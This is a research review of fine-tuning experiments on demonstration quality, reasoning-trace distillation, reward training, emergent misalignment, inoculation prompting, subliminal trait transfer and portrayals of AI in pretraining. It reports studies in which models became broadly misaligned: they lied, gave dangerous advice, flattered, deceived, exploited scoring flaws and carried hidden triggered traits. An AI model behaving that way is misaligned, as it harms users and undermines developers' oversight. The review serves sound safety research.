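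The result for famous names is evidence against a strong prestige effect, but it does not rule out a weaker one. Training on 40,000 documents that support a claim may instil it so firmly that a better source can add little. The documents also all supported the same claim, so the new training data contained no conflicts between famous and obscure sources. The famous institutions were credible as well as prominent, so even a positive result would not have shown whether status or competence was responsible.

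Status could still matter through the kind of learning that Li and colleagues demonstrated. People often quote and reprint prestigious sources, so much other text agrees with them even where they are wrong. A model that learns to favour sources in proportion to this agreement will favour prestigious ones, whether or not they are more reliable. Repetition can also work against prestigious sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that repeating a claim from less credible sources in a prompt can reverse a model's preference for a credible one.

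To isolate the effect of status, an experiment would have to keep this agreement equal for both groups. Researchers could adapt the invented newspapers so that unattributed biographies supported each group equally often, while other documents praised group A, gave its editors titles and described people deferring to them. If the model then favoured group A's claims about new people, the reason could not be that the biographies had supported group A more often. None of the experiments described here made that comparison.

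## Fine-tuning experiments on the quality of demonstrations

A written answer has no single grade, unlike a chess move, which a program can score. Its quality can mean correct content, good form, or a fit between the demonstrator and the learner. Advice on unblocking a drain, for example, may be accurate but clumsy, or polished but wrong. It may also be accurate and well written but skip steps that the model learning from it cannot fill in. Fine-tuning experiments have varied all three kinds of quality.

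### A thousand curated examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts and answers. They took most of these from question-and-answer forums and the how-to site wikiHow, and wrote 200 themselves. They wanted varied questions, all answered in the style of a helpful assistant. From the Stack Exchange forums they chose highly rated answers, then discarded those that were very short, very long or written in the first person. They trusted votes less on Reddit, where witty or sarcastic comments often outscore informative ones.

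People then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. In 43 per cent of cases, they rated LIMA's answer as equal to or better than GPT-4's. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, the figure was 65 per cent. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of a model of the same size that the team had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

In a smaller test, the team trained one model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT rated the first model's answers about half a point more helpful on a six-point scale. The filters removed both low-rated answers and answers in the wrong style, so the test doesn't show which kind of quality mattered.

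Zhou and colleagues explain their results with the "superficial alignment hypothesis". It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which of many familiar formats to use when responding to users. On this view, fine-tuning needs only a small set of examples because it mainly changes a model's default behaviour.

### Copying ChatGPT's style

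Around the same time, many developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed that their models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights. They collected about 90,000 conversations and answers that people had posted online, and trained the models on up to 150 million tokens of this text.

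Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the best model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. A LLaMA model produced a list in 13 per cent of the cases where ChatGPT did before training, and in 81 per cent afterwards. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent.

Imitating ChatGPT didn't make the models more accurate. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the score of the model with 7 billion weights fell from 17 to 10 per cent, while ChatGPT scored 31. The test counts only exact matches, so some of the drop may come from a conversational style of answering. But the imitation models also didn't improve on the tests of coding and general knowledge.

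Imitation worked better on a narrow target. Training the same model on about 6,000 short factual questions that ChatGPT had written and answered raised its test score from 17 to 22. These examples were far too few to cover the test's facts, so they probably helped the model retrieve what it already knew.

Gudibande and colleagues also repeat a warning from other researchers that training a model to confidently state a fact it doesn't know may teach it to guess. If so, a correct answer can be a bad demonstration when the demonstrator knows more than the model.

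### Does fine-tuning only select?

LIMA's evidence came mostly from people's preferences between answers, which are a weak test of ability. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On new problems of the same kind, the LIMA copy got 14.7 per cent right and the mathematics copy 46.5 per cent. Yet GPT-4o, using the prompt from the LIMA study, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4 per cent of the time.

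Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of examples. Formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning mistakes kept falling up to the full set of 7,500. Accuracy $P$ rose roughly as a power of the number of examples $D$, $P\propto D^{1/b}$, where $b$ depends on the model and task. They call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best, though they allow that the extra examples may have taught the model to apply reasoning abilities it already had.

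Researchers still disagree about whether fine-tuning on demonstrations can give a model abilities it did not gain in pretraining. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a model that matched OpenAI's o1-preview after fine-tuning on 1,000 reasoning examples, and concludes that no later training can elicit an ability that pretraining never supplied. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that this depends on the demonstrations, because ordinary imitation can instil behaviour that the base model rarely or never produces if the demonstrations contain it.

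Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability the model already has. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures this by the length of the shortest program that can reach a given score with access to the pretrained model. For many tasks a few kilobytes are enough, so the model must already contain most of what the task requires. It may still almost never perform the task unprompted.

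### Wrong answers in good order

In late 2024, developers began to release models that, before answering, write out a long reasoning trace in which they try an approach, check it and often abandon it. Training another model on such traces is a form of distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". People training a student model usually kept only the traces that ended in the right answer.

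Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested whether a model needs correct, intact demonstrations to learn to reason. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion weights, on 4,618 correct reasoning traces from the teacher model QwQ-32B-Preview. They then repeated the training with traces that had wrong answers or that they had damaged in various ways. They averaged each model's scores over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

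| Traces used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written-up solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

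The gap between training on correct and wrong answers was small, and most of it came from three problems in a set of 30. Shuffling the steps did much more harm. After training on shuffled steps, the model copied the wording of careful reasoning without its logic, and began over 92 per cent of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait" when there was nothing yet to reconsider.

The digit results show that content matters too, so the paper's subtitle goes too far in saying that only structure does. The earlier argument about majority votes may explain why the score collapses so suddenly. If each digit has a 70 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, the original still appears 37 per cent of the time and each alternative only 7 per cent, so the right digit remains the most probable. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and the traces contain no arithmetic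 to learn.

Training on correct demonstrations can make a model worse. When Li and colleagues trained a model on short worked solutions from a public data set, its score on one test fell from 84.8 to 70.4 per cent.

A larger study has since confirmed the main result. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen3 model attempt 3,000 problems 16 times each, which gave 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 wrong ones. They then trained student models from the Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Llama families on either the correct or the wrong traces. In mathematics, training on the wrong traces produced 94.7 per cent of the improvement gained from the correct ones. On tests of science, coding and general reasoning, the two groups' scores differed by only about a percentage point on average.

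The students didn't memorise the errors. When Yu and colleagues retested a student with 4 billion weights on the same problems whose wrong solutions it had trained on, its accuracy had risen by 21.5 percentage points, compared with 23.3 after training on correct solutions. However, the two sets of solutions were not matched by problem. The wrong solutions probably came more often from hard problems, which may have made them more useful in other ways.

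### Habits that prepare a model for reward training

Demonstrations can also affect what a model is able to learn later. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two models with 3 billion weights the same reward training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Both started with low scores, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60 per cent and Llama-3.2-3B only about 30.

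Even before the reward training, Qwen checked its results, backtracked from failed approaches, set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama. The team suspected that Llama showed these habits too rarely for reward training to build on them. They therefore had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write examples of the habits and fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of them before the reward training. When the examples included backtracking, Llama improved at least as much as Qwen.

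Examples that showed the right habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left Llama at 30 to 35 per cent, so longer answers alone were not enough.

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. Its experiments also used Countdown solutions, and a Gemma model with 2 billion weights solved 36 per cent of new puzzles after training on correct solutions but 16 per cent after training on wrong ones. The results probably differ because training in these experiments ended with imitation. Gandhi and colleagues added reward training afterwards, which could strengthen whichever attempts succeeded, so the examples only had to supply useful habits.

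It is less clear how these habits help. *First Try Matters* (2025) varied the share of fine-tuning traces in which a wrong answer is followed by a right one. Accuracy changed by at most 1.7 per cent, and the models became no better at correcting their own wrong answers. Training on traces with more reflection mainly improved the models' first answers. The experiment used different problems and no reward training, so it doesn't refute the Countdown result. But it suggests that a model can copy the habit of rechecking its answers without gaining much from the rechecking.

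### Why the strongest teacher is not always the best

The strongest model available is not always the best teacher. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared teachers by training ten student models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. One comparison was between long, exploratory traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and short solutions from an ordinary model of the same size. The other was between solutions from a teacher with 72 billion weights and solutions from one with 3 billion. The table gives the Qwen students' average scores on five tests, in per cent.

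| Student's weights | Long traces | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The smallest students learned more from the simpler demonstrations, and the largest learned much more from the advanced ones. Near the size where the advanced demonstrations became more useful, some of the differences are too small to mean much, but the Llama students showed a similar pattern.

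The team's explanation is that small models lack the capacity and background knowledge to follow elaborate reasoning. Training on long traces reduced the performance of a mathematics-specialised student model with 1.5 billion weights less than that of a general model of the same size. These traces include the calculations, unlike the game records used to train the chess network Allie, but a small model may still be unable to use them.

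The student with 3 billion weights scored 45.9 per cent when trained on a mix of one long trace for every four short solutions, better than with either kind of demonstration alone.

A teacher model's size is a poor guide to how well it suits a particular student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports that teachers with 235 and 671 billion parameters often produced worse students than one with 32 billion. Weak teachers could also be ineffective for strong students, and no simple rule based on size or model family predicted the best pairing. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) therefore tests the fit directly by showing a student the first part of a teacher's correct solution and measuring how often the student can finish it.

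Outside mathematics, the best teacher can depend on the task. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained students with 0.6 billion weights to summarise and classify articles. The best summariser learned from a reasoning model with 8 billion weights, while the best classifier learned from a system built on a model with 120 billion weights.

How well a demonstration suits a model depends partly on how familiar its wording is to that model. Chandra and colleagues compared training on correct solutions written by people with training on solutions written by a larger model. On competition mathematics, a Gemma model with 2 billion weights scored about 17 per cent after training on the human solutions and up to 23 per cent after training on the larger model's solutions. Even training on model-written solutions with wrong final answers worked better than training on the human ones.

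The student's loss on the model-written text was lower from the start, so that text was closer to what the student would have written. When Chandra and colleagues had a model paraphrase the human solutions, students learned more from the paraphrases than from the originals, though paraphrasing may also have spelled out steps that people left implicit. *TraceForge* (2026) reports a similar effect with newer models. With the same questions and answers, students scored 3.7 and 7.1 points higher when trained on reasoning rewritten in the style of their own model family than when trained on the strong teacher's original reasoning.

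Fine-tuning on unfamiliar text can also harm abilities that the student already had. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) finds this harm when a student is trained on another model's outputs, and finds that mixing in some of the student's own outputs reduces it. None of these experiments told the student which teacher was stronger. The results concern what a student can absorb, and provide no evidence that it learns more from a demonstrator merely because the demonstrator is more capable.

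### How reward training selects among copied behaviours

A simple version of reward training shows how quickly it can change the mixture of behaviours that a model has copied. Suppose that a model solves problems in two styles, that style $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of its attempts, and that a fraction $r_i$ of those attempts succeed. If the developers keep only the successful attempts and train the model to imitate them, the new share is

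$$p_i'=\frac{p_i\,r_i}{\sum_j p_j\,r_j}$$

Suppose style A makes up 30 per cent of attempts and succeeds 60 per cent of the time, while style B makes up the other 70 per cent and succeeds 20 per cent of the time. Each round triples the ratio of A to B, so A's share rises to 56 per cent, then 79, then 92.

To observe this in real training, researchers need to know which demonstrations each style came from. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) therefore pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion weights, on mathematical documents and up to three collections of solved problems, each in a recognisable format. TinyGSM contained short computer programs written by GPT-3.5, OpenMathInstruct1 contained programs in another style written by Mixtral, and OpenMathInstruct2 contained solutions in ordinary language written by a large Llama model. They then rewarded the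 models for correct answers to school mathematics problems and counted how often the models used each format.

In every mixture, the models soon came to use one format and rarely used the others. This was usually the format in which the model had been most accurate before the reward training. In one case, a small model initially wrote 62 per cent of its solutions in the style of OpenMathInstruct1 and 28 per cent in the style of TinyGSM. Before it had completed one pass through the training problems, it was writing mostly in the TinyGSM style.

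Contrary to the simple formula, models didn't always settle on their most accurate format. When the team doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data, the model started with similar shares of each format and was still more accurate with TinyGSM. But it settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and ended up less accurate than the first model. The amount of pretraining on a format evidently affected the outcome in a way that wasn't visible in the initial shares.

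The format a model came to use also depended on its size. With all three collections in the mixture, the small model came to use TinyGSM's programs, but the larger one came to use ordinary language, which had been its rarest format and not its most accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to solve problems correctly in ordinary language.

In the small model trained on all three collections, the selection removed some approaches that occasionally worked. The model's chance of getting at least one correct answer in 64 attempts fell slightly towards the end of training, even as single attempts became more accurate.

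The training problems also affect which behaviours reward training strengthens. In the Countdown experiment, after Llama had trained on examples of all four habits, reward training strengthened checking and backtracking but suppressed setting intermediate goals and working backwards. *Select and Improve* (2026) examined this kind of change in models that had learned two patterns of reasoning, each suited to one type of problem. Reward training taught them to match the pattern to the problem, so a pattern became more common when the training set contained more problems suited to it, without the model developing a general preference for it.

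Gandhi and colleagues also showed that a model can learn the habits from pretraining text. They had a model rewrite documents from a collection of mathematical web pages as questions, thoughts and answers. One set of rewritten documents contained checking, backtracking and the other habits, and a second had almost none. After Llama was further pretrained on 8.3 million tokens of the first set, reward training improved it about as much as it improved Qwen. Llama improved little from reward training when the further pretraining used the same amount of the second set.

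Reward training can do more than choose between behaviours a model has already learned. When Zhao and colleagues gave models with 1 billion weights reward training on school problems alone, the models also improved on harder competition problems, in one case from 33.4 to 43.8 per cent. Researchers disagree about how far such gains can go. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that reward training kept a model within the range of problems its base model could solve given enough attempts, while demonstrations from a stronger teacher extended that range.

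More recent work suggests that the skills a model learned in earlier training limit what reward training can achieve. In the controlled experiments of *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reward training helped models transfer their reasoning to unfamiliar contexts only if pretraining had included at least a small amount of data from those contexts. With the same total computation, combining midtraining with reward training outperformed reward training alone by 10.8 per cent on hard, unfamiliar tasks. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) interprets such results to mean that midtraining supplies missing basic skills, while reward training strengthens and combines them. A model could then use steps it first learned by copying to solve problems that no single demonstrator had solved.

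## Fine-tuning experiments on traits that spread beyond the demonstrations

A developer who fine-tunes a model on examples of one task usually wants it to learn that task and nothing else. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on programming exercises. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although none of the exercises did anything of the kind. They called the effect emergent misalignment. (A model is misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with what its developers intend.)

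### Insecure code and its controls

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original design. Each training example paired an ordinary request for Python code with an answer that contained a security flaw. The user had not asked for the flaw, and the answer did not mention it. After training, the researchers asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck, and had another model judge the answers.

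They also trained models on two control sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither control produced broad misalignment. The second control used the same answers as the harmful set, so the insecure code can't have caused the change by itself, and the effect depended on what the user had asked for.

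The effect is much more common in some experiments than in others. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets. Averaged over the models, insecure code led to practically no misaligned answers to the eight questions, while five combinations of a model and another data set produced them 45 to 48 per cent of the time. The two newest models changed least. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, may have changed little because the training method left much of its unusual network unchanged.

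### The persona selection model

According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, a model learns characters in pretraining, and later training makes some of them more likely to answer the user. To predict the effect of training on request $x$ with answer $y$, they ask what sort of character would give that answer. The training should make the Assistant more like that character.

This is the inference of an author from a text, except that it now changes the model's weights. Suppose that the model allows for only two characters, a malicious programmer $M$ and a helpful one $H$. A training example changes the odds between them to

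$$\frac{P(M\mid x,y)}{P(H\mid x,y)}=\frac{P(M)}{P(H)}\times\frac{P(y\mid x,M)}{P(y\mid x,H)}$$

Suppose the odds that the programmer is malicious rather than helpful start at 1 to 99, and that a malicious programmer hides a flaw in half of all answers while a helpful one includes a flaw by mistake in 1 per cent. A single flawed answer multiplies the odds by 50, which raises the probability of malice from 1 to 34 per cent. A second raises it to 96 per cent. If the user asks for flawed code to use in teaching, both characters are about equally likely to supply it, so the odds barely change. The persona selection model therefore predicts the result of the second control.

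It also accounts for stranger cases, such as one mentioned by Marks and colleagues, in which a model learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the 19th century. In another experiment, which Dubiński and colleagues reuse, 90 training examples had answers that matched facts about Hitler's life, such as a fondness for Wagner. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 then gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used the same formatting as those examples.

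Safe behaviour can also spread beyond the demonstrations. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that had learned to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned copies of it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers to one type of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. The copies became safer across many other types of request, including ones that the team had filtered out of the training data. Another model had written each copy's safe answers according to one ethical theory, and the copies tended to endorse that theory's principles in a questionnaire. For example, a copy trained on consequentialist answers agreed more with consequentialist statements than with statements about following moral rules.

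The account explains results more easily than it predicts them. Careless programmers also write insecure code, and they far outnumber malicious ones, so it could just as well predict an Assistant that is sloppy but kind. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found emergent misalignment after training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. A contrarian character might like such music and also enjoy shocking people, but few people would have predicted the misalignment beforehand.

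Better evidence comes from the models' internal activity. Marks and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues, who found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern made fine-tuned models more misaligned, and weakening it made them less so. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) tested both explanations on Qwen2.5 models. Low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small addition to the weights, moved the models' internal activity towards a misaligned persona. Training all the weights moved it slightly away, whether the models were trained on secure or insecure code. The persona explanation may therefore hold for low-rank fine-tuning but not for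 training all the weights.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds a third possibility, that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to play distinct characters. If so, some misaligned behaviour would occur because the model's characters have become less distinct, rather than because it has adopted a malicious one.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains, and they describe a range of views. At one end is the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, in which the network has alien goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. At the other end, the network is like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals. In between, the network might learn a simple mechanism that switches between characters in a way that serves a goal none of them has, such as keeping users engaged.

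One of their experiments counts against the purest version of the operating-system view, in which a finished model is still only a predictor of text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to decide which of two tasks to set. When heads meant a harmless probability problem and tails meant planning to poison a city's water, the model continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to come from the user.

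### What a stated reason changes

Tan and colleagues turned the idea behind the second control into a training method called inoculation prompting. They add a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts and leave the request out when they test the model. In one experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. Models trained with the added line "You always speak in Spanish" later answered in English, often in capitals. Models trained with a line about capitals instead answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

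The same method worked on insecure code. When every training prompt described the model as a malicious, evil assistant, GPT-4.1 still learned to write insecure code but rarely gave misaligned answers elsewhere. A prompt that described subtle errors in the code also protected the model, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors did not.

Tan and colleagues suggest that emergent misalignment occurs because the training answers imply malicious intent, which shifts the model away from its helpful Assistant persona. In their account, the instruction explains the intent, so the shift is unnecessary. They also give a more general explanation that does not involve character. An instruction to speak Spanish makes a Spanish answer less surprising to the model, so training puts less pressure on the weights to change. If the instruction raises the probability of starting in Spanish from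 0.01 to 0.9, the loss on that choice drops from 4.6 to 0.1. This explanation covers both languages and insecure code, while the persona explanation fits Spanish less well because speaking it implies little about a person's morals. The two explanations are compatible, because an answer that fits the character the model already expects is also unsurprising.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke that attributes some of the protection to having any fixed prompt during training. The model may simply learn to show the trait when that prompt is present. The paper also notes that the method has given only partial protection in reward training, where the aim was to stop models from exploiting flaws in the scoring.

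Dubiński and colleagues found that a stated reason can hide a trait without removing it. They retrained GPT-4.1 on the second control, in which users request insecure code for a good reason, and again saw almost no misalignment on the ordinary questions. But when they surrounded the questions with text resembling the training requests, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same surrounding text. For GPT-4o, the model in the original study, the figure was only 0.3 per cent.

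This weakens the explanation that a model simply infers the Assistant's character from its actions. If the user's reason had fully explained the insecure code, the code should not have been evidence of anything bad about the Assistant in any context. But GPT-4.1, at least, kept some of the trait, which appeared on prompts that resembled the training data. Models trained with the "malicious, evil" instruction also kept some of it. Telling them to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI" was enough to produce misaligned answers, although it didn't have this effect on the original GPT-4.1.

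Simply diluting harmful examples with harmless ones has a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. But when a user's complaint about being bored on a road trip was changed to one about a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

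### Which fictional characters the Assistant resembles

The demonstrations so far were things the Assistant itself said. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether the Assistant also takes on traits from people in stories. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the helper is insulted and starts giving subtly harmful advice. In later conversations about other topics, the model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of cases when the user became rude and never when the user stayed polite. After training on 6,000 harmless stories instead, it gave harmful advice to rude users in 0.9 per cent of cases.

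The persona selection model has some trouble explaining this. Someone who writes a story about a saboteur is not especially likely to be a saboteur, so the request and answer are weak evidence about the Assistant's own traits. Yet a character's traits seem to be able to pass to the Assistant even when it is only narrating.

The Assistant copied some characters more than others. In one set of stories, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The Assistant mostly picked up the habit of talking about bees. When a system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer) made the model dismissive, it copied the dismissive characters more. The researchers call this the affinity effect, meaning that a persona copies most from the characters that resemble it.

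They then varied the characters' status by linking some to an elite university, such as Yale or Cambridge, and others to a less selective one, such as the University of Northern Iowa. The characters were otherwise alike, and the university played no part in the plot. The Assistant copied more of the elite characters' odd habits and, in a separate experiment, more of their moral beliefs.

Of the training experiments described so far, this one comes closest to showing a prestige bias. The researchers doubt that the model was deferring to elite sources, partly because Slocum and colleagues found that a source's credibility did not affect how strongly a model adopted its claims. The researchers conclude instead that the model represents the Assistant as similar to people from elite universities. The result with the dismissive persona supports this conclusion, since a general tendency to copy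 admirable people would not have led the model to copy dismissive ones. A more direct test would be to prompt the model to play a graduate of a less selective university and check whether its preference reverses. Even if resemblance fully explains the result, a status cue still affected which behaviour the model copied.

### Portrayals of AI in pretraining text

If the Assistant takes after characters that resemble it, fictional and real AI systems should strongly influence its behaviour. Marks and colleagues note that when they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a mention of a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in writing about AI takeover.

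Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text. One version used the ordinary text, and another left out most material about AI. For the other two, the team added generated documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems facing high-stakes decisions behaved badly in one version and well in the other. The models then chose between two actions in thousands of scenarios, such as whether to make a successor model loyal to its developers or to itself. The scenarios fell into two groups, and the generated documents covered situations like those in only one of them.

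| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Examples of good behaviour had by far the largest effect, and it extended to situations the documents had not covered. The evidence that bad portrayals make models misbehave is weaker. A model choosing at random would score 50 per cent, so neither 45 nor 51 per cent shows much of a tendency to misbehave, and the added bad examples made no difference to the other questions. The stories of good behaviour often showed an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it, which may have taught the models to recognise the better answer.

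The models still differed after identical fine-tuning. With a prompt asking the model to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one pretrained on good examples made misaligned choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The model pretrained on bad examples also made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may suppress a behaviour more easily if the model has learned to represent it clearly.

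Good portrayals did not protect the models from emergent misalignment when the team later trained them on narrowly harmful data. The study trained each model only once, and its two-option questions measure what a model says an AI should do more than what it would do in a long task.

### A preference hidden in numbers

A trait can also spread through text that has no visible connection to it, unlike the text in the experiments above. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. Afterwards, the student tended to name owls as its favourite animal. The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student came from the same original model.

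A simplified version of their theoretical argument shows why a shared origin helps. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights and that a small change $\Delta_T$ gives the teacher its trait. For an input $x$, let the matrix $J_x$ describe how the model's output responds to each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J_x\Delta_T$. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\Delta_S=\eta J_x^{\top}J_x\Delta_T$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number, and so

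$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J_x\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student's weights therefore move in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever $x$ is about. Copying the teacher's numbers can also copy part of the change that made the teacher like owls. If the student starts with different weights from the teacher, its outputs depend on its weights differently, so the guarantee no longer holds.

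In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for the transferred change inside two open models. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifted its internal activity in a particular direction, and training the student on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activity in nearly the same direction. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the acquired preference. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the shift directly to the model did not change its stated preference, and neither did training on numbers. Different models represent the same animal by different directions, which would explain why transfer between them is hard.

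It is possible, however. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared many pairs of small models, mostly with 160 million weights. They counted the students whose preference for the target animal was stronger than that of every control student.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
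| Same starting weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared origin thus helps greatly but is not strictly required. Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones in which each number appeared about as often as in the teacher's output. In the Pythia models, these sequences still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer between copies of the same model. Earlier work on larger models found that shuffling the numbers destroyed most of the effect, so the signal may take different forms in different models. Many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after training long enough to harm the student's general language ability.

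Subliminal learning is hard to explain with the persona account because nothing in a list of numbers indicates what sort of character would write it. Yet the student acquires an ordinary preference, stored in much the same way as one that comes from a prompt. The persona account may describe what changes in the student without predicting which data will change it.

### Traits that travel together and traits that separate

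Models fine-tuned on another model's answers often start claiming to be that model. Those answers are normally in the style of the model that wrote them. A set of 36 fine-tuning runs in August 2026 separated author from style by having GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash imitate one another. Each run trained one of three student models on 1,000 answers, with explicit mentions of identity removed.

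Students trained on one model's impression of another, such as Gemini's impression of GPT, wrote more like the imitated model. Measured by a classifier trained to recognise the three writers, their style was 10.6 percentage points closer to that model than the style of students trained on the same writer's normal answers. Claims to be the imitated model rose by only 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The students trained on impressions still claimed to be the actual writer 17.7 points more often than students trained on answers by people.

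The separation may not be so clean. In 35 of the 36 cases, the classifier attributed the student's writing mainly to the actual writer, so the students may have claimed the identity that matched most of their style. One student, DeepSeek-V3.1, shifted its claims considerably towards Claude after training on Gemini's imitations of Claude. Most combinations had only one training run, although two repeats of the strongest combination gave the same pattern. The study also measured identity only by what the students said when asked, and a model's stated name may have little to do with the rest of its behaviour.

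Misaligned traits separate as well. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour and compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the original eight questions. In 68 per cent of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible result. The score on the eight questions accounted for 76 to 79 per cent of the variation in hostility to humans, false statements and abusive language, but only 43 per cent for flattery and 28 per cent for deception. If fine-tuning simply selected one stock villain, all of these should rise and fall together. They look more like a cluster of related traits with a few that vary on their own. (Each model trained only once per data set, so some of the differences could be chance.)

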